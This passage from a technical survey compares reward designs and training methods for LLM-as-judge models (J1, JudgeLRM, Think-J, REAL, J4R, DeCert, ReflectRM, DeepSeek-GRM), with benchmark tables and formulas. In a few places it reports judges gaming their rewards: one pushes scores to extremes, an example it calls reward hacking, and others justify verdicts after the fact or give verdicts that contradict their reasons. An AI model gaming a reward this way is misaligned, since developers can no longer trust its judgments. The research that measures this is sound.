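*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares judges' reasons with those of human annotators. It splits the annotators' written explanations for their preferences into separate points and measures how many of those points the judge also makes. In one example, the user wants ads of at most 100 characters. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini both pick the right answer, but o3 counts the characters and makes three of the four human points, while o3-mini praises the emojis and makes none.

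Each team then trained two judges, one with a reward based only on the verdict and the other with a reward based on both the verdict and the reasons.

| Measure | Before training | Reward for the verdict | Reward for verdict and reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lai and colleagues, 14B judge: accuracy on HelpSteer3 | 74.1% | 75.5% | 76.3% |
| Same judge: correct verdicts with mismatched reasons | 40.0% | 46.9% | 29.2% |
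| Lai and colleagues, 8B judge: correct verdicts with mismatched reasons | 45.8% | 44.6% | 34.6% |
| Wang, Liu and colleagues: human points that the judge made | 25% | 21% | 37% |
| Wang, Liu and colleagues: reasons that praise one answer without comparing | 17.8% | 62.0% | 0.05% |

With the verdict reward alone, the 14B judge became slightly more accurate but its reasons got worse, and the same happened on two other benchmarks. The 8B judge's reasons hardly changed, so the decline isn't inevitable. The most striking change, in one-sided praise, suggests that the judge had started to pick a winner first and justify it afterwards. Wang, Liu and colleagues' two judges earned almost the same reward for their verdicts during training, as the theory predicts if careful checking and easier cues work equally well on the training pairs.

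Lai and colleagues' results partly reflect agreement with Gemini 3 Pro, which wrote the reference reasons. Unsurprisingly, Gemini 3 Pro itself had the lowest rate of mismatched reasons on all three benchmarks. Lai and colleagues also acknowledge that a judge could give a valid reason that the reference lacks.

### Training on the quality of the analysis

The obvious remedy is to reward the analysis as well as the verdict. Lai and colleagues gave a reward of 1 only if the verdict was right and a second model found that the reasons matched the reference. Wang, Liu and colleagues multiplied the verdict reward by a score for how many of the points humans had raised also appeared in the judge's list, and how early they appeared. When they rewarded only the reasons, the judge learned to give verdicts that contradicted its reasons, so the reward needed both parts.

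The combined reward also improved accuracy on harder tests. On JudgeBench, Wang, Liu and colleagues' 14B judge scored 79.1%, compared with 70.0% for the version trained only on verdicts. This large gain required human-written reasons for each label, in addition to the label itself.

*ReflectRM* (Qin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses only the verdict labels. It samples several judgments of the same pair of answers, then pairs an analysis that led to the right verdict with one that led to the wrong verdict. The judge reads the question, both answers and both analyses, and chooses the better analysis. GRPO trains the judge on four comparisons of answers for every comparison of analyses.

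Qin and colleagues controlled for the amount of training data in an experiment with Qwen3-4B. Ordinary GRPO on 13,700 comparisons of answers gave an average of 77.6% on RewardBench and RMB, another benchmark for reward models. Adding 3,400 more comparisons of answers raised this to 79.1%, while adding 3,400 comparisons of analyses instead raised it to 80.3%, about 1.2 points higher.

At inference time, ReflectRM can also apply this skill to its own judgments. It writes eight judgments and compares the analysis in its most confident one with each of the other seven. The analyses that win then vote on the verdict. This takes about twice the compute of an ordinary vote over eight judgments. It raised the same average from 80.3% to 81.9%, but picking the voters at random still reached 80.9%, so comparing the analyses accounts for about one point of the gain.

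The gains in position-consistent accuracy were larger. Averaged over five benchmarks, the 4B judge rose from 54.3% before training to 59.7% with ordinary GRPO, 61.7% with the mixed training, and 64.5% with the extra comparisons at test time. For an 8B judge, the figures were 59.8%, 61.0%, 62.5% and 63.7%.

ReflectRM doesn't really solve the problem of lucky verdicts. The label for the better analysis still comes from the verdict, so a worthless analysis that happens to reach the right verdict counts as the better one. The two analyses also always support opposite answers, so a judge can pick the better analysis by working out which answer is better, without evaluating the reasoning. Qin and colleagues argue that comparing analyses lowers the risk of rewarding after-the-fact justifications, but their experiments don't test this. Part of ReflectRM's benefit may come from showing the judge an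 argument for each answer.

DeCert, a method from Sun and colleagues, compares judgments within groups that all reached the correct verdict. GRPO with a verdict reward learns nothing from these groups. DeCert breaks each judgment's reasoning into claims, then scores whether the evidence supports them, whether they cover the important differences between the answers, and whether the verdict follows from them. The highest- and lowest-scoring judgments in each group become a pair for DPO. Adding about 3,000 of these pairs to training on verdicts raised position-consistent accuracy from 46.7% to 52.9% on RM-Bench and from 39.1% to 42.6% on JudgeBench.

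Some of that improvement may come from more training data, and some from GPT-4o, which wrote three of the eight judgments in each group. Sun and colleagues also note that better explanations don't prove that the judge decided for the reasons it gives. Still, DeCert uses SFT and DPO with no reinforcement learning, so the choice of what to reward is largely separate from the choice of training method.

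### How far apart the methods are

Davis and Recht show that several of these algorithms maximise the average over prompts of an increasing function $h(p)$, where $p$ is the probability of a correct output for a given prompt. The algorithms differ in their choice of $h$. For the plain policy gradient, $h(p) = p$. For rejection sampling that trains on the average of the correct samples for each prompt, $h$ is close to $\log p$. For GRPO, it is close to $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$.

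The slope of $h$ determines how much each pair counts during training. The table gives this slope for three levels of difficulty, using the version of rejection sampling that Xu and colleagues used for FARE, which samples four judgments from the judge and keeps one correct one.

| Chance of a correct verdict | Plain policy gradient | Rejection sampling, one kept of four | GRPO, idealised |
|---|---|---|---|
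| 10% | 1 | 3.4 | 3.3 |
| 50% | 1 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| 90% | 1 | 1.1 | 3.3 |

Rejection sampling emphasises pairs that the judge usually gets wrong. Some of these are hard and some are mislabelled. A mislabelled pair for which the judge rejects the given label 90% of the time gets about three times the weight of a correctly labelled pair that it gets right 90% of the time. GRPO gives the two equal weight. Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any of these scales to the plain one. They compare the choice to choosing between two standard loss functions for classifiers, which usually lead to similar results.

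They also point out that every version has the same ideal solution, which puts all the probability on correct outputs. That is true when a checker decides what is correct, as in maths, but not quite true for human preferences. For example, people might prefer the shorter answer in 60% of a set of pairs that look alike to the judge. The plain policy gradient and GRPO both do best by always choosing the shorter answer, which matches 60% of the labels. An objective of $\log p$ does best by choosing it 60% of the time. With one judgment kept of four, the best rate is about 64%, at which a single judgment matches only 53% of the labels.

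A judge trained with reinforcement learning would therefore look better on contested pairs than one trained with rejection sampling, even if both had learned the same things about the answers. A majority vote over several judgments would remove most of the difference.

No sharp mathematical boundary separates SFT from reinforcement learning. A developer can move gradually from SFT to reinforcement learning by sampling more often, including wrong judgments and changing the weights. The gap between the two should be widest for a judge trained for a long time on one batch of old traces, and much narrower for FARE-8B, which generated new traces about 50 times during training.

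## Labels and rewards for training a judge by reinforcement learning

To train a judge by reinforcement learning, a developer needs pairs of answers with a known winner and a rule that scores each sampled judgment. Whitehouse and colleagues kept both very simple when they trained J1, so their recipe is a good baseline for more elaborate ones.

### J1's synthetic pairs

J1 uses the same roughly 22,000 training pairs as EvalPlanner. About 17,000 are built from WildChat requests and 5,000 from MATH, a dataset of competition problems. No person compared the answers. For a maths problem, the worse answer is a sampled solution that does not reach the known result. WildChat requests mostly have no known result, so the worse answer is a good answer to an altered version of the request, as in Self-Taught Evaluators.

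In one example, a user describes three objects in a line. According to the clues, the bag is to the left of the table and the box is to the right of the table, but the bag is also to the right of the box. The user asks whether this is possible, and it isn't. In the altered puzzle, the bag is to the left of the box and the box is to the left of the table, which is possible. The worse answer solves the altered puzzle correctly and concludes "possible".

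A judge can get this pair right by solving the original puzzle. But the worse answer also misstates a clue, placing the bag to the left of the box when the user said the opposite. A judge that only checks whether each answer restates the question correctly therefore earns the same reward as one that solves the puzzle.

### What these labels teach about real preferences

Every synthetic pair in J1's data contains an answer that is wrong or off target. People comparing chatbots often choose between two acceptable answers, and J1's data doesn't show which they would prefer. The table compares J1 with the Llama models it started from.

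| Test | Llama-3.1-8B | J1-8B | Llama-3.3-70B | J1-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, ordinary chat | 92.7% | 92.9% | 96.9% | 96.1% |
| RewardBench, hard chat | 46.1% | 80.3% | 77.4% | 90.1% |
| RewardBench, safety | 64.4% | 85.6% | 77.6% | 91.9% |
| RewardBench, reasoning | 74.7% | 83.9% | 89.6% | 94.9% |
| PPE, correctness | 54.7% | 59.2% | 65.7% | 72.9% |
| PPE, human votes | 56.4% | 60.3% | 65.9% | 66.3% |

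On RewardBench, both sizes of the judge made their largest or nearly largest gains on hard chat, probably because the test pairs resemble the training pairs, as with Self-Taught Evaluators. The safety gain is more surprising because no step of the recipe targets harmful requests. Within PPE's correctness half, the 70B judge gained most on MATH problems, from 73.1% to 86.0%.

The 70B judge gained 0.4 points on human votes, within the margin of error of about 0.9. EvalPlanner, trained with DPO on the same pairs, lost 0.3 points on votes and gained 4.5 on correctness. The pattern therefore probably comes from the data and not from reinforcement learning.

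Judges may also have little room to improve on the votes. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 differ by 19 points on correctness but by less than one on votes (67.1% and 68.0%). A scalar reward model trained on 237,000 preference pairs reached only 68.3%. J1-8B did gain 3.9 points, so training on synthetic pairs can improve a weaker judge's accuracy on real preferences.

Labels based only on correctness can also make a judge worse at chat. Xu, Zhou and colleagues at Salesforce (*J4R*, 2025) trained 7B judges on about 10,000 pairs of right and wrong answers to maths and logical reading questions. One judge started from CompassJudger-7B, which already had general training as a judge. Its accuracy fell from 83.3% to 77.8% on a test of helpfulness and safety, and from 70.0% to 67.7% on long answers to open questions, though it rose from 64.2% to 66.9% on summaries. Another judge started from the ordinary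 Qwen2.5-7B and improved on all three tests, by 4 to 12 points. Training on such narrow data seems to reduce accuracy on other tasks only when the judge already has general skill.

### A reward of one or zero

For each prompt, J1 generates five judgments and uses GRPO to train the judge on their rewards, which are 1 if the verdict matches the label and 0 if it doesn't. Five is a small group, which makes it more likely that all the judgments earn the same reward and the pair provides no training signal. If the judge has a 90% chance of getting a pair right, this happens 59% of the time, compared with 43% for a group of eight.

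Whitehouse and colleagues chose which version of J1 to keep based on its accuracy on RewardBench, so its scores on that benchmark are probably slightly inflated. They also retrained the 8B judge with various changes to the training recipe. In the table, the KL penalty is GRPO's penalty for moving away from the reference policy, and the entropy bonus is a reward for more varied output.

| Change to J1-8B | PPE, votes | PPE, correctness | RewardBench | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | FollowBenchEval |
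|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.3 | 59.2 | 85.7 | 73.4 | 42.0 | 48.3 |
| Penalty for a wrong verdict | 60.0 | 59.1 | 85.4 | 70.8 | 44.9 | 42.0 |
| Reward for correct format | 60.2 | 58.3 | 85.6 | 71.8 | 40.3 | 49.3 |
| Plan-first prompt | 59.1 | 58.9 | 85.8 | 71.8 | 44.3 | 50.2 |
| No KL penalty | 59.8 | 59.4 | 84.9 | 69.8 | 42.9 | 48.3 |
| Entropy bonus | 59.3 | 58.9 | 84.1 | 71.7 | 39.4 | 42.4 |
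| Two scores, no verdict | 60.7 | 59.7 | 85.8 | 72.3 | 41.7 | 46.3 |
| Two scores and a verdict | 59.7 | 59.3 | 85.1 | 71.5 | 41.4 | 41.0 |

The row for the wrong-verdict penalty is the most informative, because the penalty should have had no effect. If three of five judgments are correct, GRPO gives each correct one an advantage of +0.82 and each wrong one −1.22, whether a wrong verdict earns 0 or −1. The two recipes can differ only in how they treat outputs with no readable verdict, yet their scores differ by 2.6 points on RM-Bench, 2.9 on JudgeBench and 6.3 (13 pairs) on FollowBenchEval.

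That looks like ordinary variation between training runs. By this standard, most of the other differences in the table are too small to interpret. The entropy bonus is the clearest exception, since it lowered the score on all six tests and made the traces longer and more repetitive.

J1's performance depends little on its *seed prompt*, the instructions used throughout training. The default prompt instructs the judge to think before answering, while the alternative has it write an evaluation plan and then carry it out, as EvalPlanner does. The two trained judges never differ by more than 2.3 points, whereas asking an untrained Llama model to reason changed its RewardBench score by ten points. This is probably because training adapts the weights to whichever prompt the developer picks.

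Whitehouse and colleagues attribute J1's accuracy to habits it learned in training, such as listing criteria and writing its own reference answer. But both are instructions in the default prompt, so finding them in the traces doesn't show that J1 learned them through reinforcement learning.

### JudgeLRM's reward

A reward of 1 or 0 ignores everything about a judgment except which answer won. JudgeLRM learns from pairs for which GPT-4 had given each answer a score from 1 to 10, and Chen and colleagues built a reward that uses those scores. It is the sum of four terms:

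- **Format:** +1 if the reasoning and scores are in the right tags and in the right order, −0.5 if a score is outside the range, and −1 for severe errors.
- **Ranking:** +2 if the judge ranks the answers as GPT-4 did, and −1.5 if not.
- **Score:** +1 if both scores match GPT-4's exactly, or +0.6 if the ranking is right and the two errors add up to at most 2.
- **Confidence:** +0.2 if the ranking is right and the gap between the scores is at least as wide as GPT-4's.

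Suppose GPT-4 gave the two answers 3 and 8. A correctly formatted judgment then earns the following.

| Judge's scores | Format | Ranking | Score | Confidence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 8 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.2 | 4.2 |
| 2 and 9 | 1 | 2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 3.8 |
| 4 and 8 | 1 | 2 | 0.6 | 0 | 3.6 |
| 1 and 10 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0.2 | 3.2 |
| 6 and 6 | 1 | −1.5 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 8 and 3 | 1 | −1.5 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |

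Scores of 2 and 9 receive a higher reward than 4 and 8, although 4 and 8 are closer to GPT-4's scores. The confidence term slightly favours exaggerating the gap between the two scores, but the score term limits how far the judge can widen that gap before its reward falls.

Chen and colleagues made the ranking term the largest because which answer wins matters more than the exact scores. GRPO partly undoes this. If all eight judgments in a group rank the answers correctly, and seven earn a reward of 3.6 while one earns 4.2, the one with 4.2 gets an advantage of +2.65. The only correct judgment of eight would get the same advantage under a simple 1-or-0 reward. Training on pairs that the judge already ranks correctly therefore still has a strong effect, but the judge learns to match GPT-4's scores from them.

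Removing the score and confidence terms lowered agreement with human labels on PandaLM's test from 78.3% to 75.8%, and F1 from 75.1 to 70.4. Most of the drop in F1 seems to involve ties. When Chen and colleagues excluded the roughly 10% of pairs that people had labeled ties, removing the terms lowered F1 by only about one point, from 83.5 to 82.4. The extra terms therefore did little to help the judge pick the better answer when there was one.

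They also tried rewarding length, with a bonus of 0.2 for traces longer than 120 tokens and a penalty of 1 for reaching the token limit. Agreement didn't change, and F1 fell by nearly 4 points.

### Think-J and the conflict over format

Huang and colleagues used a reward with three terms for Think-J:

$$r = r_{\text{accuracy}} + \beta\, r_{\text{format}} + \gamma\, r_{\text{strength}}$$

The accuracy term is 1 or 0, as in J1. The format term is 0 for correct formatting and −0.5 otherwise. The third term concerns *preference strength*, a rating from 1 (slightly better) to 3 (much better) that the judge gives along with its verdict. If a dataset has no strength labels, a scalar reward model can estimate them from the gap between its scores for the two responses.

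As published, the strength term equals the distance between the judge's rating and the label, which would reward larger errors, so the formula is presumably missing a minus sign.

| Setting | Qwen2.5-32B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Best setting for each model | 90.5% | 84.1% |
| No format term ($\beta = 0$) | 79.4% | 80.3% |
| No strength term ($\gamma = 0$) | 89.5% | 84.1% |
| Small strength term ($\gamma = 0.2$) | 90.5% | 81.3% |
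| Large strength term ($\gamma = 0.5$) | 74.8% | 73.7% |

On RewardBench, the strength term raised the larger model's score by at most a point, and a weight of 0.5 lowered both models' scores badly. At that weight, being two steps off on strength counts for as much as the whole verdict, so the reward can favor getting strength right over picking the winner.

Dropping the format term lowered the 32B Think-J judge's score by 11 points, and by 25 in the reasoning category, whereas adding one to J1 did not help. These results are hard to reconcile. J1's main reward already gives 0 to a judgment with no readable verdict, so a separate format term is largely redundant. The same should be true for Think-J, unless its longer closing sentence, which states both a verdict and a strength, is easier to get wrong. The term should also have mattered less for Think-J, because it first learned the format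 from 707 worked examples, while J1 had no such warm-up.

Neither paper reports repeated runs, so one unlucky run could explain part of the drop. The Llama column warrants extra caution because its row for $\gamma = 0.2$ matches, in every category, a row that Huang and colleagues report elsewhere for a different reward.

For that other reward, the judge scored both answers from 0 to 100, and the reward depended on the gap between the scores. The judge learned to push its scores to the extremes, an example of *reward hacking*, in which a model earns reward without doing the task better. With the gap term, RewardBench accuracy was about 3 points lower for both Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. JudgeLRM's confidence term limits this problem because its reward is fixed at 0.2 however wide the gap becomes.

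### A reward for numerical scores

Pointwise judges often have to match a reference score, such as a human rating from 1 to 5. A reward given only for an exact match treats a 4 and a 1 as equally wrong when the reference is 5. *REAL* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposed a reward that takes the distance between the scores into account, and how it measures that distance matters.

After the judge writes a trace $t$, it assigns a probability to every possible score $k$. REAL takes the mean of this distribution as the judge's prediction,

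$$\hat{s}_\theta(x,a,t) = \sum_k k\,\pi_\theta(k \mid x,a,t)$$

and gives the trace the reward

$$r_\theta(t) = -\big(\hat{s}_\theta(x,a,t) - s^*\big)^2 + \lambda \log \pi_\theta(s^* \mid x,a,t)$$

where $s^*$ is the reference score. The first part penalises the squared error of the mean. The second, weighted by $\lambda$, rewards putting more probability on the reference score itself.

Suppose the reference score is 5. After one trace, the judge puts 90% probability on a 5 and 10% on a 4. After another, it puts 80% and 20%. If the judge picks the most likely score, both traces lead to a 5, so an exact-match reward is the same for both. The mean scores are 4.9 and 4.8, with squared errors of 0.01 and 0.04, so REAL rewards the first trace more.

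This reward depends on the weights $\theta$, which the ordinary policy gradient doesn't allow for. Applying the product rule gives two terms:

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}_t\big[r_\theta(t)\big] = \mathbb{E}_t\big[r_\theta(t)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(t \mid x,a) + \nabla_\theta r_\theta(t)\big]$$

The first term makes traces more probable if they lead to good predictions. The second improves the prediction that follows a given trace, as supervised training would. TRACT, an earlier SFT method, uses only the second term, on traces the model has written beforehand.

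Zhang and colleagues wanted judges whose scores correlate with the reference scores. Correlation is calculated over a set of scores, so it can't be the reward for a single judgment. They prove that squared error is a suitable substitute, because the prediction that minimises it also gives the highest possible Pearson correlation. That prediction is the average reference score given the information available to the judge.

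They trained Mistral-7B on about 100,000 scored answers from the Prometheus project and averaged the correlation over four tests. TRACT reached 0.632. Further training by reinforcement learning with an exact-match reward raised this to 0.641, and a reward based on the squared error of the most likely score gave 0.634. REAL reached 0.679. The gain came from using the judge's probabilities, which distinguish between traces that end in the same score. Measuring the distance from the correct score did not help by itself. Wang, Zhang and Choi had found something similar for prompted judges, whose mean scores were more useful than their most likely ones.

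Most of the benefit came from the effect on the traces. The correlation was still 0.673 without the second term of the gradient, and 0.660 without the $\lambda$ part of the reward.

The improvement came entirely from the three tests that differ from the training data. On the fourth, which has the same source as the training data, REAL scored 0.932 and TRACT 0.939. Training the larger Qwen3-32B with REAL raised its average score from 0.527 to 0.710, but on FLASK, one of the four tests, its rank correlation fell slightly, from 0.604 to 0.586.

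### Right in one order or in both

A judge rewarded for correct verdicts can still favour an answer because of its position. In JudgeLRM, Qwen2.5-7B was tested by swapping the order of the answers. Training reduced the share of pairs in which it favoured the first answer from 13.0% to 5.4%, but the share in which it favoured the second barely changed, from 9.9% to 10.1%.

Whitehouse and colleagues tried three remedies for J1. Their standard recipe trains on every pair in both orders, with both versions in the same batch. Another remedy gives a reward of 1 only if the judge is right in both orders. If the judge is right with probability $p_1$ in one order and $p_2$ in the other, and the two judgments are independent, the expected reward is $p_1 p_2$. A small increase in $p_2$ then raises the expected reward in proportion to $p_1$, and vice versa. For a judge that is right 90% of the time in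 one order and 20% in the other, a small improvement in the weak order raises the expected reward 4.5 times as much as the same improvement in the strong one. With the ordinary reward, both improvements raise it equally.

The third remedy is a pointwise judge, which sees and scores one answer at a time. Training uses the same pairs, without reference scores. Both judgments receive a reward of 1 if the better answer gets the higher score.

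The table gives results for the 8B judges on PPE's correctness half. The last column is the average accuracy over the two orders. For pointwise judges, a tie counts as half right.

| Judge | Right in both orders | Verdict flips, or ties | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, pairwise, untrained | 30.2% | 44.1% | 54.4% |
| J1, each pair in one random order | 38.3% | 36.7% | 58.0% |
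| J1, each pair in both orders | 39.1% | 36.8% | 58.8% |
| J1, reward only if right in both orders | 43.9% | 28.7% | 58.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, pointwise, untrained | 42.9% | 25.1% | 55.5% |
| J1, pointwise | 53.8% | 9.4% | 58.5% |

Training on both orders made almost no difference here, but on JudgeBench it raised position-consistent accuracy from 36.6% to 42.0%. The stricter reward raised it further, to 45.4%, and the pointwise judge reached 57.7%.

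All four J1 versions have nearly the same average accuracy and differ mainly in how often their verdict changes when the two answers are swapped. The stricter reward made some of these inconsistent verdicts correct in both orders, but it made others wrong in both orders. The share of pairs that the judge got right in neither order rose from 24.1% to 27.4%.

The pointwise judge's lead of nearly 15 points over the standard pairwise judge therefore comes mostly from how the two are scored. A pairwise judge that guesses at random gets 25% under the two-order rule, while a pointwise judge that guesses at random, with 9.4% ties, gets about 45%. The pointwise judge doesn't seem to be more capable of picking the better answer, but a developer who needs consistent verdicts still has good reason to prefer it.

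The 70B judges show the same pattern. The pairwise judge was right in both orders 61.2% of the time, and the pointwise judge 65.0%. Their average accuracies were 72.6% and 71.9%, respectively. Averaging 32 scores for each answer removed most of the ties and brought the pointwise judge to 74.8%. A majority vote over 32 pairwise judgments raised single-order accuracy only from 72.9% to 73.7%.

A later version of the J1 paper adds J1-Qwen-32B-MultiTask, which was trained on pairwise and pointwise judging together. It scored 4 points higher than J1-70B on the correctness half of PPE (76.8%) and about the same on RewardBench (93.6%). It started from Qwen3-32B, which could already reason at length, so these scores don't show whether training on both formats helped.

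### Comparing judgments across orders

Xu and colleagues kept the same reward for a correct verdict but changed how GRPO compares judgments. Ordinary GRPO treats the two orders of a pair of answers as unrelated prompts, each with its own group of judgments. If a judge always picks the first answer in a pair, its judgments are all correct when the better answer comes first and all wrong when it comes second. Every reward within a group is then the same, so every advantage is zero and the judge learns nothing from the pairs where its position bias is worst.

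Their method, Equivalent Initial State GRPO, samples 16 judgments in each order and compares them in two ways. Judgment $i$ in order $\ell$, with reward $r_{i,\ell}$, gets the advantage

$$A_{i,\ell} = \frac{r_{i,\ell} - \operatorname{mean}(\text{all } 32)}{\operatorname{std}(\text{all } 32)} + \frac{r_{i,\ell} - \operatorname{mean}(\text{order } \ell)}{\operatorname{std}(\text{order } \ell)}$$

For the judge that always picks the first answer, the second term is still zero. But the mean reward over all 32 judgments is halfway between the reward for a correct judgment and the reward for a wrong one, so the first term gives +1 to the 16 correct judgments and −1 to the 16 wrong ones. The judge becomes less likely to pick the first answer in the order where that answer is wrong.

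The shared term uses the mean over both orders as a baseline, so over many samples it only raises accuracy in each order separately. This is a weaker effect than the one Xu and colleagues describe, which is teaching the judge that the two orders are equivalent. Unlike J1's stricter reward, the shared term gives no extra reward for judging both orders correctly. It does provide a signal from groups that would otherwise have none, but that signal is noisy because the average over both orders is a poor baseline for either one.

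They tested the method on JudgeBench and on ReasoningJudgeBench, a new benchmark of 1,483 pairs. They built the new benchmark in the same way, with GPT-4o's right and wrong answers to questions in maths, multi-step reasoning, specialist subjects and everyday reasoning. All the judges below started from CompassJudger-7B and used the same 10,000 pairs. The average accuracy is calculated from the other two columns, assuming that every judgment gave a verdict.

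| Training | JudgeBench: both orders | Flips | Average | ReasoningJudgeBench: both orders | Flips | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.1% | 31.1% | 64.7% | 37.7% | 31.4% | 53.4% |
| GRPO, one order per pair | 52.0% | 26.6% | 65.3% | 41.3% | 24.5% | 53.6% |
| GRPO, both orders, twice the training time | 51.7% | 22.3% | 62.9% | 42.0% | 22.1% | 53.0% |
| Shared term only | 49.1% | 30.6% | 64.4% | 38.0% | 31.4% | 53.7% |
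| Both terms (J4R) | 56.9% | 18.9% | 66.3% | 45.0% | 19.5% | 54.8% |

J4R beat ordinary GRPO by 4.9 points on JudgeBench and by at least 3 on ReasoningJudgeBench, and it changed its verdict least often on both. Training with only the shared term brought almost no improvement, which fits the point about noise.

J4R's training, like J1's, made the judge much more consistent but only slightly better at recognising the right answer. Average accuracy on ReasoningJudgeBench rose by 1.4 points, to 54.8%, where guessing gives 50%. Of the verdicts that stopped changing with the order of the answers, about three fifths became correct in both orders and two fifths became wrong in both.

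J4R's advantage over ordinary GRPO also depended on the number of judgments per pair. With 16 or 24 instead of 32, J4R scored about 41% on ReasoningJudgeBench, no better than ordinary GRPO with 32. With 64 it scored 44.7%. The 4-point jump between 24 and 32 is odd, since group size should have a gradual effect, and repeated runs would show how much of the jump is luck. Part of ReasoningJudgeBench also comes from ReClor, a collection of logical reading questions that supplied some of the training pairs.

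J4R did well for its size. On JudgeBench it beat GPT-4o, which scored 50.3%, and RM-R1-32B, a judge more than four times as large, which scored 54.3%. On ReasoningJudgeBench it scored 45.0%, just behind RM-R1-32B's 46.4%. J4R's traces are also short, at about 270 tokens, so 30 of its judgments take roughly as much compute as one from RM-R1-32B. A majority vote over 30 judgments raised its JudgeBench score to 64.9%. OpenAI's o1, a general reasoning model whose developer has described no judge-specific training, scored 83.7% on JudgeBench and 73.1% on ReasoningJudgeBench with only a prompt.

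## Comparisons on the same model and data

Published judges differ in starting model, training pairs, prompt and amount of training, so ranking them can't show which training method works best. Five projects give better evidence because each trained two or more judges from one model on the same or nearly the same labels. Think-J, J1 and JudgeLRM each compare a judge trained by reinforcement learning with one trained some other way. In *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained DeepSeek-GRM in two stages and measured what each stage adds. In *Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning for Enhanced Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge*, Wu, Kan and colleagues (2026) trained judges of images, including MT-RL-Judge.

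The table gives accuracy in percent, except in the last four rows, which give F1. "Answer-first SFT" covers judges that write only a verdict or put it before the explanation. A dash means the comparison did not include that type of judge.

| Judge and test | Prompted | Answer-first SFT | Trace SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think-J, Qwen2.5-7B: RewardBench | 77.4 | 83.5 | 79.8 | 83.3 | 85.3 |
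| Think-J, Llama-3-8B: RewardBench | 68.8 | 54.6 | 74.8 | 83.2 | 84.1 |
| J1 and EvalPlanner, 8B: PPE, correctness | 54.7 | – | – | 52.8 | 59.2 |
| J1 and EvalPlanner, 8B: RewardBench | 69.5 | – | – | 83.0 | 85.7 |
| J1 and EvalPlanner, 70B: PPE, correctness | 65.7 | – | – | 70.2 | 72.9 |
| J1 and EvalPlanner, 70B: RewardBench | 85.4 | – | – | 93.8 | 93.3 |
| DeepSeek-GRM, 27B: average of four benchmarks | 66.1 | – | 68.8 | – | 68.7, or 69.9 after trace SFT |
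| JudgeLRM, 7B: PandaLM | 59.8 | 68.0 | – | – | 75.1 |
| JudgeLRM, 7B: JudgeLM | 78.3 | 83.1 | – | – | 84.7 |
| MT-RL-Judge, 30B: six familiar tasks | 67.3 | 79.9 | – | – | 79.7 |
| MT-RL-Judge, 30B: safety, unfamiliar format | 73.1 | 49.4 | – | – | 82.2 |

Reinforcement learning comes first or close to first in every row, but only Think-J has a result in every column, and many of the gaps are small. When two judges are scored on the same $N$ pairs, the gap between them depends only on the pairs that exactly one of them gets right. If $d$ is the share of such pairs, the standard error of the gap is about $\sqrt{d/N}$. On RewardBench's 2,985 pairs, that gives a 95% margin of 1.1 points if $d$ is 10%. If the two judges' mistakes are unrelated, $d$ is about 26% and the margin is 1.8 points. A gap of more than two points on RewardBench is therefore probably not due to the choice of test pairs,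 but a gap of less than one point could easily be.

These margins don't account for random variation between training runs. Two J1 recipes that should have been equivalent differed by 0.3 points on RewardBench but by about 3 on JudgeBench, so when each method is trained only once, there is some doubt about any gap of about 3 points on a small test.

### Copying good traces or rewarding them

Trace SFT and reinforcement learning are natural to compare because both are meant to make good reasoning more common. Huang and colleagues trained Think-J on about 9,100 preference pairs from HelpSteer2, mixed with 707 judgments whose traces came from DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model. On RewardBench, GRPO beat trace SFT by 5.5 points with Qwen2.5-7B and by 9.3 with Llama-3-8B, and both gaps are far larger than sampling error.

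The trace SFT judges look strangely weak, though, since thousands of extra worked examples barely changed their scores or lowered them. Fine-tuning on the 707 R1 judgments alone gave 80.0% for Qwen and 76.5% for Llama. Adding the HelpSteer2 traces lowered these scores to 79.8% and 74.8%. With HH-RLHF, an older and noisier preference dataset, they were 79.7% and 72.2%.

The source of those examples may explain this. When the judge got a pair wrong, Huang and colleagues took a correct trace from a *critic*, a copy of the same model trained to write reasoning for a given verdict. A critic that is given the winner can write a plausible case for it without identifying why it won. This makes its text a poor source for learning to judge, and GPT-4's after-the-fact feedback was a weakness in the Prometheus data for the same reason.

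GRPO also involved more training, with ten passes over the data and eight judgments sampled per pair in each pass, or nearly 800,000 judgments in total. SFT made three passes over the same number of pairs, or about 30,000 examples. This extra compute could account for part of the gap, and the experiment has no SFT judge that used similar compute to generate and filter traces.

The DeepSeek-GRM experiments test trace SFT under more favorable conditions. The judge, built on Gemma-2-27B, reads all the answers to a question together, writes principles for evaluating them, then writes a critique and scores each answer from 1 to 10. For the SFT stage, the much larger DeepSeek-V2.5 wrote three judgments for each training example. Liu and colleagues discarded the wrong judgments and dropped any example that DeepSeek-V2.5 judged correctly all three times. They also sampled one more judgment per example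 with the correct answer given as a hint. They mixed the resulting 186,000 judgments with about 1.07 million general instruction examples.

The second stage was GRPO on 237,000 examples from the same preference datasets, with four judgments per prompt and a reward of 1 or −1. Because they also trained versions without one stage or the other, the results form a two-by-two design:

- With general instruction data only, the average over RewardBench, RMB and the two halves of PPE was 66.1%.
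- Trace SFT alone raised it to 68.8%.
- Reinforcement learning alone raised it to 68.7%.
- Trace SFT followed by reinforcement learning reached 69.9%.

Liu and colleagues take the rise from 66.1% to 68.7% as a sign of how important online training is, but trace SFT produced about the same rise. If the two stages taught the judge different things, their separate gains of 2.7 and 2.6 points should have added up to 5.3. Together they gave 3.8, so what they teach seems to overlap.

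The extra 1.1 points from reinforcement learning after SFT are close to the smallest difference that an average over these four benchmarks can detect. The gain also depends on how the judge produces its output. The figures above come from always choosing the most likely next word. When the judge instead sampled one judgment at a moderate temperature, reinforcement learning barely changed its score, from 67.8% to 67.9%. When it sampled eight judgments and added up their scores, reinforcement learning raised the result from 69.3% to 70.6%.

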